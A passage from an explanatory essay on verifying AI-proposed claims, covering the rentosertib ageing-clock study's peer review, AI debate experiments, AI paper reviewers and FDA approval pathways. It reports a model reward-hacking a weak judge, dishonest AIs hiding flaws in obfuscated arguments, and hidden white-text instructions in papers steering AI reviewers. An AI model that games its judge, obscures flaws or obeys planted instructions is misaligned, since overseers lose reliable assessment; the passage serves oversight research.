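3. Pay a fixed fee plus a bonus for each error, with the largest bonuses for errors that change the conclusion. A neutral person should decide how serious each one is, since a bonus also encourages trivial objections.
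4. Plant some errors, and tell reviewers that they exist but not where they are.
5. Publish the objections and replies, including any disagreements that remain.

Planted errors help to estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten in total, which leaves about four undetected. Real errors are often harder to spot than planted ones, so the true number may be higher.

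The detection rate also determines how strongly a clean report supports a claim. If half of all claims have a fatal flaw, a clean report raises the chance that a claim is sound to 59% when the reviewer finds 30% of fatal flaws, and to 83% when the reviewer finds 80%.

### The rentosertib study

In September 2026, Nature Biotechnology published a study in which an AI-designed drug appeared to make patients' blood look younger, and published the referees' objections with it. Insilico Medicine developed the drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within three or four years. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein involved in scarring.

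*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the original trial, which randomised 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. Lung capacity rose by 98 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml on placebo, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood samples taken from 42 of the patients at the start and after two, four and 12 weeks, and used the results to calculate six ageing clocks.

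Six clocks, three dosing schedules and three later dates give 54 comparisons with the start of the trial or with placebo. Nature Biotechnology's *Peer Review File* reports that 21 were statistically significant. One referee warned that the clocks share many proteins, so a chance result on one could appear on several. In response, the team repeatedly shuffled patients between the groups at random and reran the analysis, finding an average of 0.15 significant results per shuffle. With an average that low, chance would produce 21 or more in at most about one in 140 shuffles, even if chance results always came in large clusters. The drug almost certainly changed something that the clocks measure.

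After four weeks, age estimates from clocks trained on calendar age had fallen by 2.7 to 3.5 years in one group. Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, gives these figures for 60 mg once a day, while The Next Web gives them for 30 mg twice a day. The Next Web's account fits better with the referees' comments that the largest effects were in the twice-daily group.

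The Next Web quotes the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, who found the agreement between six separately built clocks more convincing than the size of the effect. But as with the 16 clocks in TranslAGE, all the scores came from the same blood, so they aren't independent evidence.

### The objections and the replies

The referees' main objection was that rentosertib may have treated the patients' lungs without slowing ageing. Many of the proteins that differ between old and young people also differ between sick and healthy people. The team, led by Insilico's founder Alex Zhavoronkov, replied that improvements in lung capacity were only weakly correlated with falls in clock age. A referee answered that a patient's inflammation can fall while lung capacity stays the same. The study was also too small to measure the correlation precisely. A measured value of 0.2 in 30 people, for example, is compatible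 with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

The team had also shown that the drug changed more of the proteins used by the clocks than known markers of scarring. A referee called this circular. The clocks are built from proteins that change with age and health, so a drug that improves health will tend to change them. The team agreed and deleted the figure. It kept a comparison with UK Biobank, a large British health study, in which some of the drug's effects weakly opposed the normal changes of ageing, but accepted that this couldn't settle the question.

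Another objection concerned the 29 patients whose blood the team hadn't analysed. The team first replied that the 42 patients it had analysed were those who finished the trial without severe side effects that made them stop, and that the trial's protocol had set this rule in advance. A referee objected that leaving out people harmed by the drug could make the drug look better. The team then said its description had been imprecise, and that the actual conditions were finishing the trial, giving an exact age and consenting to the protein tests.

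Six of the 42 had severe side effects, two of them on placebo, and the pattern stayed the same when the team removed all six. That check doesn't account for people who left the trial. Seven of the 71 stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, and their blood might have looked older.

The effect also faded between weeks four and 12, when several clocks moved back towards their starting values. A drug that slows ageing should have a lasting or growing effect. The team had no blood from week eight, but it found that only 5–9% of the protein changes had disappeared by week 12. It suggested that clocks trained on slow changes over a lifetime may be inaccurate when the body responds quickly to a drug. That explanation also casts doubt on the main evidence that the drug affected ageing, which came from the clocks.

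A higher dose also did not reliably produce a larger effect. Of the 18 comparisons for each schedule, nine were significant for 30 mg twice a day, seven for 60 mg once a day and five for 30 mg once a day. Yet lung capacity improved most on 60 mg once a day. The team suggested that two smaller doses keep the drug's level in the blood steadier. A referee pointed out that nobody had predicted this pattern, and the team accepted that it might be spurious. With about ten patients in each group, the difference between nine significant results and seven means very little.

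The referees also asked the team to adjust for age, sex and severity of disease. The team adjusted for age, but said at first that it had no access to data on the other two. It later got permission to use sex and body mass index (BMI), and adjusting for them made little difference. It also ran 54 tests of whether BMI predicted the fall in clock age. Three passed the usual 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce. The team did not mention adjusting for severity in its replies.

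By the final version, the team had changed its description of the study from a report of age reversal to a "blueprint" for using clocks in trials. One referee wrote that the team had addressed the concerns "mainly by backtracking on their claims". The publicity was less cautious. According to The Next Web, Insilico's summary described falls of up to six years on certain clocks, and Zhavoronkov spoke of trillions of dollars in savings from adding three years to everyone's life.

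Further analysis of these 42 patients cannot show whether rentosertib lowered ageing-clock readings by slowing ageing or by treating lung disease. A new trial could give rentosertib or a placebo to older people with healthy lungs, take blood every month for at least a year, and keep testing people who stop treatment. Another could give patients with lung scarring either rentosertib or nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. If nintedanib lowered the readings as much, treating the lungs would be the more likely explanation. The team looked for data on other drugs for lung scarring but found none it could use.

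Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that it had begun a phase III trial of rentosertib in lung patients. The trial should show whether the drug helps their lungs, but not whether it slows ageing.

### Debate between AI systems

The referees could spot a circular argument because they understood how clocks work. When an AI's reasoning is too difficult for the available experts, another AI might find the flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge who knows less than either. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

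A debate can be short even when the evidence is enormous, because it follows only the point in dispute. Suppose two AIs disagree about how many deaths are recorded in a million patient records. Each AI gives a total for each half of the records. They then split a half on which they disagree and repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single record, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle far harder questions than by checking one AI's answer directly (in complexity theory, PSPACE instead of NP).

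"AI Safety via Debate" tested adversarial review on handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Its success rate fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, which shows that it helps to make each side commit to a claim before the review.

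Debates in natural language have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology, with no text hidden from the judge.

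| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74%, with one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
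| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

Carro and colleagues chose their human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs, but hearing from a single adviser didn't help. Based on the percentages, there were only about 92 judges, so the final score of 58% has a margin of error of about ten points and may be no better than guessing, which would score 50%. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's score could also be due to chance.

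Accuracy rose to 65% when small groups of people read a debate and then voted, with confident members' votes counting for more. Discussing the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even without that requirement, outnumbered members gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, though panels of different models did the opposite. A review panel should therefore record each member's verdict before discussion begins.

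Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for judging a single claim. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy began to fall. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers.

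In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw.

### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

A dishonest AI can make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the mistake, even knowing there is one. Suppose the AI defends the anti-inflammatory pill with a chain of 200 chemical reactions. If the opponent has to name the faulty reaction and can't, the AI wins with a false claim. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

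In the solution by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the AI that proposes the argument (the prover) breaks its claim into smaller ones, and a second AI (the estimator) gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two AIs debate that smaller claim in the same way. If the argument has a flaw that neither AI can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover can't show which of them is unreasonable. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than its opponent.

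The drawback is that the method also rejects some correct arguments. If each of 200 independent steps has a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 82%. At 99% each, it is 13%. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99%, so the method rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. The prover then has to find an argument that doesn't, if there is one. An early version of the main theorem also contained an error, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

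### When the missing fact lies in the future

Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed on heads if the coin is never revealed. Debating whether the pill will prevent disability in 2045 poses a similar problem. Debate can settle whether a trial left out patients, or whether an older drug with the same target caused infections, because the judge can check the records. But two AIs could agree on every such fact and still disagree about whether the pill will work, and the judge might then side with the more persuasive one.

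To guard against this, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges gave probabilities, so they could answer 50% if they had learned nothing useful. The judge could also compare the two AIs' forecasts of early results, but one result would be only weak evidence. If one AI gives a 70% chance that the pill will reduce new frailty within three years and the other gives 50%, a reduction would favour the first AI by a ratio of only 1.4.

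In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study that both sides accept as fair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported that everyday happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

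They could resolve the conflict because the data already existed. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

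### Bounties and committees

The ERROR project, which researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, pays people to look for mistakes in influential published papers. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. The papers' authors also receive a small payment, which is larger if the reviewer finds nothing serious. But authors have to agree to take part, so those with the most to hide can refuse. A funder could avoid this problem by making such a review a condition of its grants.

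Regulators' advisory committees question a company in public before the regulator makes a decision. At the FDA, staff who have analysed the trial data present their view alongside the company's, and committee members vote simultaneously, which makes it harder to follow the majority. Members get no bonus for finding a flaw, and their votes are not binding. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that between 2010 and 2021 the FDA approved almost all new drugs that received a positive vote and about a third of those that received a negative one, including aducanumab.

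### AI reviewers

AI can check far more papers than any committee, but the early tests were discouraging. Liu and Shah (2023) planted one error in each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found seven. Son and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 real errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one, although some of the others may have been real errors nobody had noticed. Current models are much stronger, so anyone using one should measure its detection rate again with planted errors.

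Text can also manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text that people wouldn't see. Ye and colleagues (2024) found that hidden text could raise an AI's average score for a paper from about 5.3 to 8.0 out of ten. Software can remove hidden text, but not a confident tone. To test whether tone sways the AI, a reviewer can give it the same data with a plain write-up and a persuasive one, then compare its verdicts.

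AI judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), wrong approvals made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 test conditions. Critics invented objections in 1–2% of cases on one set of questions and 3–11% on programming problems. An AI's specific objection is therefore usually more useful than its approval, because a person can check whether the objection is right. Insilico has deposited rentosertib's protein data and released its software, so anyone can have an AI search the analysis for errors and check its findings by hand.

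## Deciding before the final result is known

After every check, the chance that a drug works may still be only 25%, and somebody has to decide whether to use it. That chance is high enough for some people but not for others, depending on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect and how much harm waiting would do.

### A rule for acting early

The choice is usually between using a drug now and waiting for a trial to finish. Waiting is a mistake if the drug works, and using it now is a mistake if it doesn't. People should act now if:

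p × L > (1 − p) × H

Under the same rule, people should use the drug now if p is greater than H ÷ (H + L), where p is the chance that the drug works, L is what people lose by waiting if it works, and H is what they lose by using it if it doesn't.

Suppose the anti-inflammatory pill has a 25% chance of working, and a decisive trial would take eight years. One possible user is a frail man of 80 whose scarred lungs will probably kill him within a year. The other is a healthy woman of 45 who hopes to age more slowly. The figures in the table are invented.

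| | Frail man of 80 | Healthy woman of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the pill works, after side effects | 12 months of life | 24 months of life |
| Lost by waiting (L) | 12 months, because he would die first | 4.8 months, because she would miss 8 of 40 years' treatment |
| Lost by taking a useless pill (H) | 2 months, from side effects | 2.4 months, from a 2% chance of losing ten years |
| p × L | 3.0 months | 1.2 months |
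| (1 − p) × H | 1.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Chance of working needed to act now | 14% | 33% |
| Decision | Take it | Wait |

The woman would gain twice as much from a working pill as the man, but she can still get most of that gain by starting after the trial. If she compared taking the pill now with never taking it, she would wrongly conclude that she should start today.

Her decision depends heavily on the 2% risk, the figure she knows least about. If the risk were 0.5%, she would need only an 11% chance that the pill works, and she should take it. A trial of 150 people with no serious harm would only just rule out a 2% risk. Ruling out a risk above 0.5% would take about 600 people with no serious harm, and even a trial that size couldn't reveal a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

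If the harm stops when people stop taking the pill, H is smaller. The number of people exposed multiplies both sides of the rule equally, so it doesn't change the answer if everyone must decide at once. Usually some people can wait, so if 500 take the pill first and it proves harmful, a million others can avoid it.

### Widening use in stages

Even the first few doses should be spread out. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, a few minutes apart. Within a day, all six were in intensive care with failing organs. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six.

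Researchers should also decide in advance what would make them stop, because it is easy to explain away bad news about a drug they believe in. Suppose 200 people take the pill for a year, and about four would normally have a serious infection. The researchers might agree to stop if ten do. A harmless pill would trigger this rule less than 1% of the time, a pill that doubles the risk about 28% of the time, and a pill that triples it about 76% of the time. Because the rule would usually miss a doubled risk, passing this stage justifies testing the pill in a larger group but not general use.

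Stopping early for success needs a stricter rule. If researchers test a useless drug five times as the data come in, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that it works.

When supplies are short, a lottery can decide who gets the drug first, so ordinary use produces evidence. The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine this way from 1986. It couldn't reach every baby at once, so vaccination teams began using it in random order over about four years. Researchers could then compare children born at the same time who had and hadn't been vaccinated, and follow them into adulthood to see who developed liver cancer. A health service could introduce the drug clinic by clinic, in random order. Once every clinic has it, the service can compare only early starters with late ones, so a quick rollout provides less evidence.

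Follow-up must continue after the rollout. Doctors must follow about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Linking prescriptions to hospital and death records is the cheapest way to follow them, and also covers people who have stopped taking the pill.

Builders can use the same rule for the thirty-year coating, with money in place of months of life. For a handrail, waiting for better evidence might mean losing $1,000 in savings, and an early failure might cost $1,000 to repaint, so a 50% chance that the coating lasts is enough. For a hard-to-reach bridge cable, the savings might be $100,000 and the cost of an early failure $5 million, so builders would need to be 98% sure that the coating lasts.

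Owners should therefore first use the new coating on parts that are easy to replace and in places where rust endangers nobody, while inspectors examine test panels on the agreed schedule. An owner of many structures should also limit the share that uses the coating, because defects can appear after a material is already in wide use. Polyamide backsheets were on tens of millions of solar panels before the cracks showed.

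### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it improves the final outcome. Under accelerated approval, the company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and then run a confirmatory trial.

The record in cancer is mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, a 2024 study, examined 46 approvals that were more than five years old. In 20 cases (43%), later trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 they showed neither, and seven were still awaiting results. The FDA had converted about 63% of the 46 to regular approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review, while 22% had been withdrawn from the market for that use. At least nine won regular approval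 without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

The FDA could do this because many confirmatory trials also measured a surrogate. Of 48 conversions in the study's wider sample, 28 relied on a surrogate. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that seven relied on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. It quotes Cliff, one of the researchers, who warns that the FDA loses much of its power to demand further trials once it converts an approval.

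BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objects that a drug can save lives even if no trial has proved it. Its example is Gleevec, which turned a fatal leukaemia into a manageable disease. Gleevec received accelerated approval in 2001 based on surrogate endpoints and full approval two years later based on progression-free survival, and nobody will run a randomised trial to show that it lengthens life. This is a good reason not to count all 19 drugs as failures. But Gleevec's effect was obvious because it was so large, and few drugs have an effect nearly that large.

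Negative results can also take years to arrive, and withdrawing an approval can take years more. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes four cancer drug approvals that were later withdrawn. The first negative results came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months. Outside cancer, Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

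According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, 38% of accelerated approvals for diseases other than cancer have become regular approvals, 6% have been withdrawn and 56% are still undecided. Companies typically planned to submit their confirmatory results 4.6 years after approval.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to address these delays. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

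These powers don't apply if the FDA grants regular approval from the start. Most cancer drugs tested on surrogates now reach patients this way, according to a July 2026 JAMA study of 385 approvals for adult cancers, reported in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

| Share of approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure was overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
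| Main measure was progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main measure was response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Trial had no comparison group | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Response rate predicts survival less well than progression-free survival does, so the evidence became weaker, while for most of these drugs no one was required to confirm it. The figures don't show how many of the drugs fail to help. Some of the shift may be due to drugs for rare cancers, where a large randomised trial is difficult.

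The pill would be unlikely to qualify for accelerated approval. The pathway is for serious diseases, which excludes the healthy woman of 45, and there isn't enough evidence that any ageing clock is reasonably likely to predict longer life.

### The FDA's test for AI models

Companies also use AI to produce some of the evidence they send to regulators. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes seven steps for deciding whether to trust an AI model used this way. The company states the question, defines what the model will do, and assesses the risk of relying on it. It then writes a plan for testing the model, carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that job.

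The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's two examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the decision relies so heavily on the model and a mistake could kill someone. In the other, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of medicine. A mistake would still be serious, but the risk is medium because staff also measure a sample from every batch. A high-risk model has to meet stricter standards, and the company has to disclose more about it.

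The framework doesn't cover drug discovery, so if an AI only proposed the pill, the FDA would judge the pill like any other drug. But if the company used an AI-built ageing clock as its main evidence that the pill works, the model's risk would be high, and the company would have to show that the clock is credible for that purpose.

The FDA issued the framework in January 2025 as a non-binding draft. Turnover among the agency's leaders has since made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that in July 2026 the FDA's drug centre added AI to the guidance it planned to issue this year. In November the FDA (2026), which now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, still described advancing a regulatory framework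 for it as a key priority.

### Could better drugs make trials shorter?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI will produce drugs with larger effects and fewer side effects. In a June 2026 essay on AI policy, he argues that such drugs need smaller trials, and that regulators designed the present system for drugs that often fail. Candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through that system, and he expects a large number of new ones to "jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and dose, computer-generated control groups, and new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing. He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval.

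In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are different things, because even an excellent drug has to be given to people long enough to show a benefit. She says Amodei predicts that trials will take one year. But in the transcript of the February interview she is criticising, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than today but "not infinitely fast".

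By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial needs about 632 events (illnesses or deaths) to detect a drug that cuts their risk by 20%, but only about 65 to detect one that halves it. A trial the size of TAME would record 65 events in about seven months, compared with five years for 632. So Amodei is right about drugs with large effects that begin quickly. But a seven-month trial can't show whether the benefit lasts, and no drug has come close to halving the rate of age-related disease. If the best drug an AI finds cuts the risk by 20%, the trial will still take years.

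Teslo also argues that trials are useful for more than confirming what a drug does. Researchers learn from small early trials how a disease behaves in people, and AI systems trained mostly on data from cells and animals need that information to design better drugs. She wants to make early trials easier to start, as they are in Australia, where most need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there begin about twice as fast as in the United States.

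Slow trials also discourage companies from developing drugs. Only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development, although the disease has an unusually good animal model. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts quick surrogates, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. She and Amodei both want better surrogates, but she doubts that AI can supply them by itself, given how long it took to gather the scattered records on bone density.

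Faster paperwork would help less than either reform. OpenAI reports that clinical trials took an average of 89.8 months in 2014–2018, while the FDA's own review now takes 9.9 months. The agency plans to monitor trial results as they arrive, which its chief AI officer says could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). This could shorten the gaps between trials, but researchers would still have to wait just as long for participants to fall ill.

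Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that the FDA should name the uncertainty that each piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. If a laboratory test or a validated model can resolve it, the agency should accept that instead of a trial. Chemical comparisons may make another patient trial unnecessary for a close copy of an existing biological medicine, but an Alzheimer's drug with an untested target still needs a randomised trial. Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to test their models against outcomes in real patients, not against other models.

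The pill belongs with the Alzheimer's drug. The proposal would still save time on the pill, because a good model might replace some dose-finding studies. The proposal's weakness is that regulators can list only the uncertainties they have thought of. Few doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide wondered whether the drugs killed people. A randomised trial that counts every death can catch a harm that nobody listed, so the FDA should be reluctant to drop such a trial for a new kind of drug.

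### One pill from proposal to decision

Suppose an AI picks the anti-inflammatory pill from 1,000 candidates because it lowered the age estimated by an ageing clock in mice. The claim is that the pill cuts the rate of serious age-related disease and death by at least a fifth in people over 70. A 10% starting chance that this is true would be generous, so the reviewers start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They give no credit for the AI's persuasive explanation. All the results and likelihood ratios below are invented.

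| Check | Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance the claim is true | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | No independent evidence yet | – | 5% | Spend a few thousand dollars on checks |
| Repeat in a second laboratory | New mice are less frail, a measure the AI never saw | 1.5 | 7% | Pay for a mouse lifespan study |
| Mouse lifespan study at three sites | Both sexes live longer | 3 | 19% | Give volunteers their first doses |
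| Mechanism | The pill blocks its target in people. Variants that lower the protein go with fewer heart attacks but more pneumonia | 1.5 | 26% | Run a one-year trial in 200 people |
| Ageing clock | The clock falls by a year | 1.2 | 30% | Pay for an adversarial review |
| Adversarial review | The clock result was a change in cell mix, and the company hadn't counted people who left with infections | Remove the 1.2, then apply 0.7 | 20% | Lower the dose and sell nothing |
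| Three-year trial in 2,000 people over 70 | Fewer become frail, and infections rise only slightly | 4 | 50% | Begin staged use in older people at high risk |
| Confirmatory trial in 3,000 people | A fifth fewer serious diseases and deaths | 32 | 97% | Offer it widely to people over 70 |

The mouse study is strong evidence about mice, but its ratio is only 3 because many drugs that help mice do nothing for people. The frailty trial has a ratio of 4 because it would succeed 60% of the time if the claim is true and 15% of the time if it is false. It could succeed even if the claim is false because a pill that eases sore joints could make people less frail without preventing any disease. The confirmatory trial has a ratio of 32 because it has an 80% chance of detecting the claimed effect and a 2.5% chance of succeeding with a useless pill.

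The decision rule explains why use begins after the frailty trial. Suppose a high-risk person of 75 would lose six months of healthy life by waiting for a pill that works, and four months by taking one that doesn't. Taking the pill makes sense only if the chance that it works is at least 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%. The estimated chance stayed below 40% until the frailty trial, even when the clock result looked good. The confirmatory trial should already be enrolling when use begins, because people will be less willing to risk a placebo once they can buy the pill.

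The woman of 45 should still wait. If there is an even chance that a benefit in people over 70 also appears in those who start at 45, her chance of benefit is 25%, below the 33% she needs. After a successful confirmatory trial, it rises to about 48%. She could then reasonably start, preferably in a randomised rollout for people of her age.

The starting odds matter most in the middle of the process. If the reviewers had started at 1%, the frailty trial would have raised the chance to only 16%, which is too low for anyone aged 75 to begin. The confirmatory trial would still have raised it to 86%.

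The checks would take about 18 years if carried out one after another. Testing volunteers while the mice are still alive would save about two years, and enrolling people in the confirmatory trial during the frailty trial would save more.

If the confirmatory trial fails, the chance falls from 50% to 17%, well below the 40% that justified early use. The company should then stop selling the pill. It should agree to this in writing before the first sale, when it has no customers to lose.
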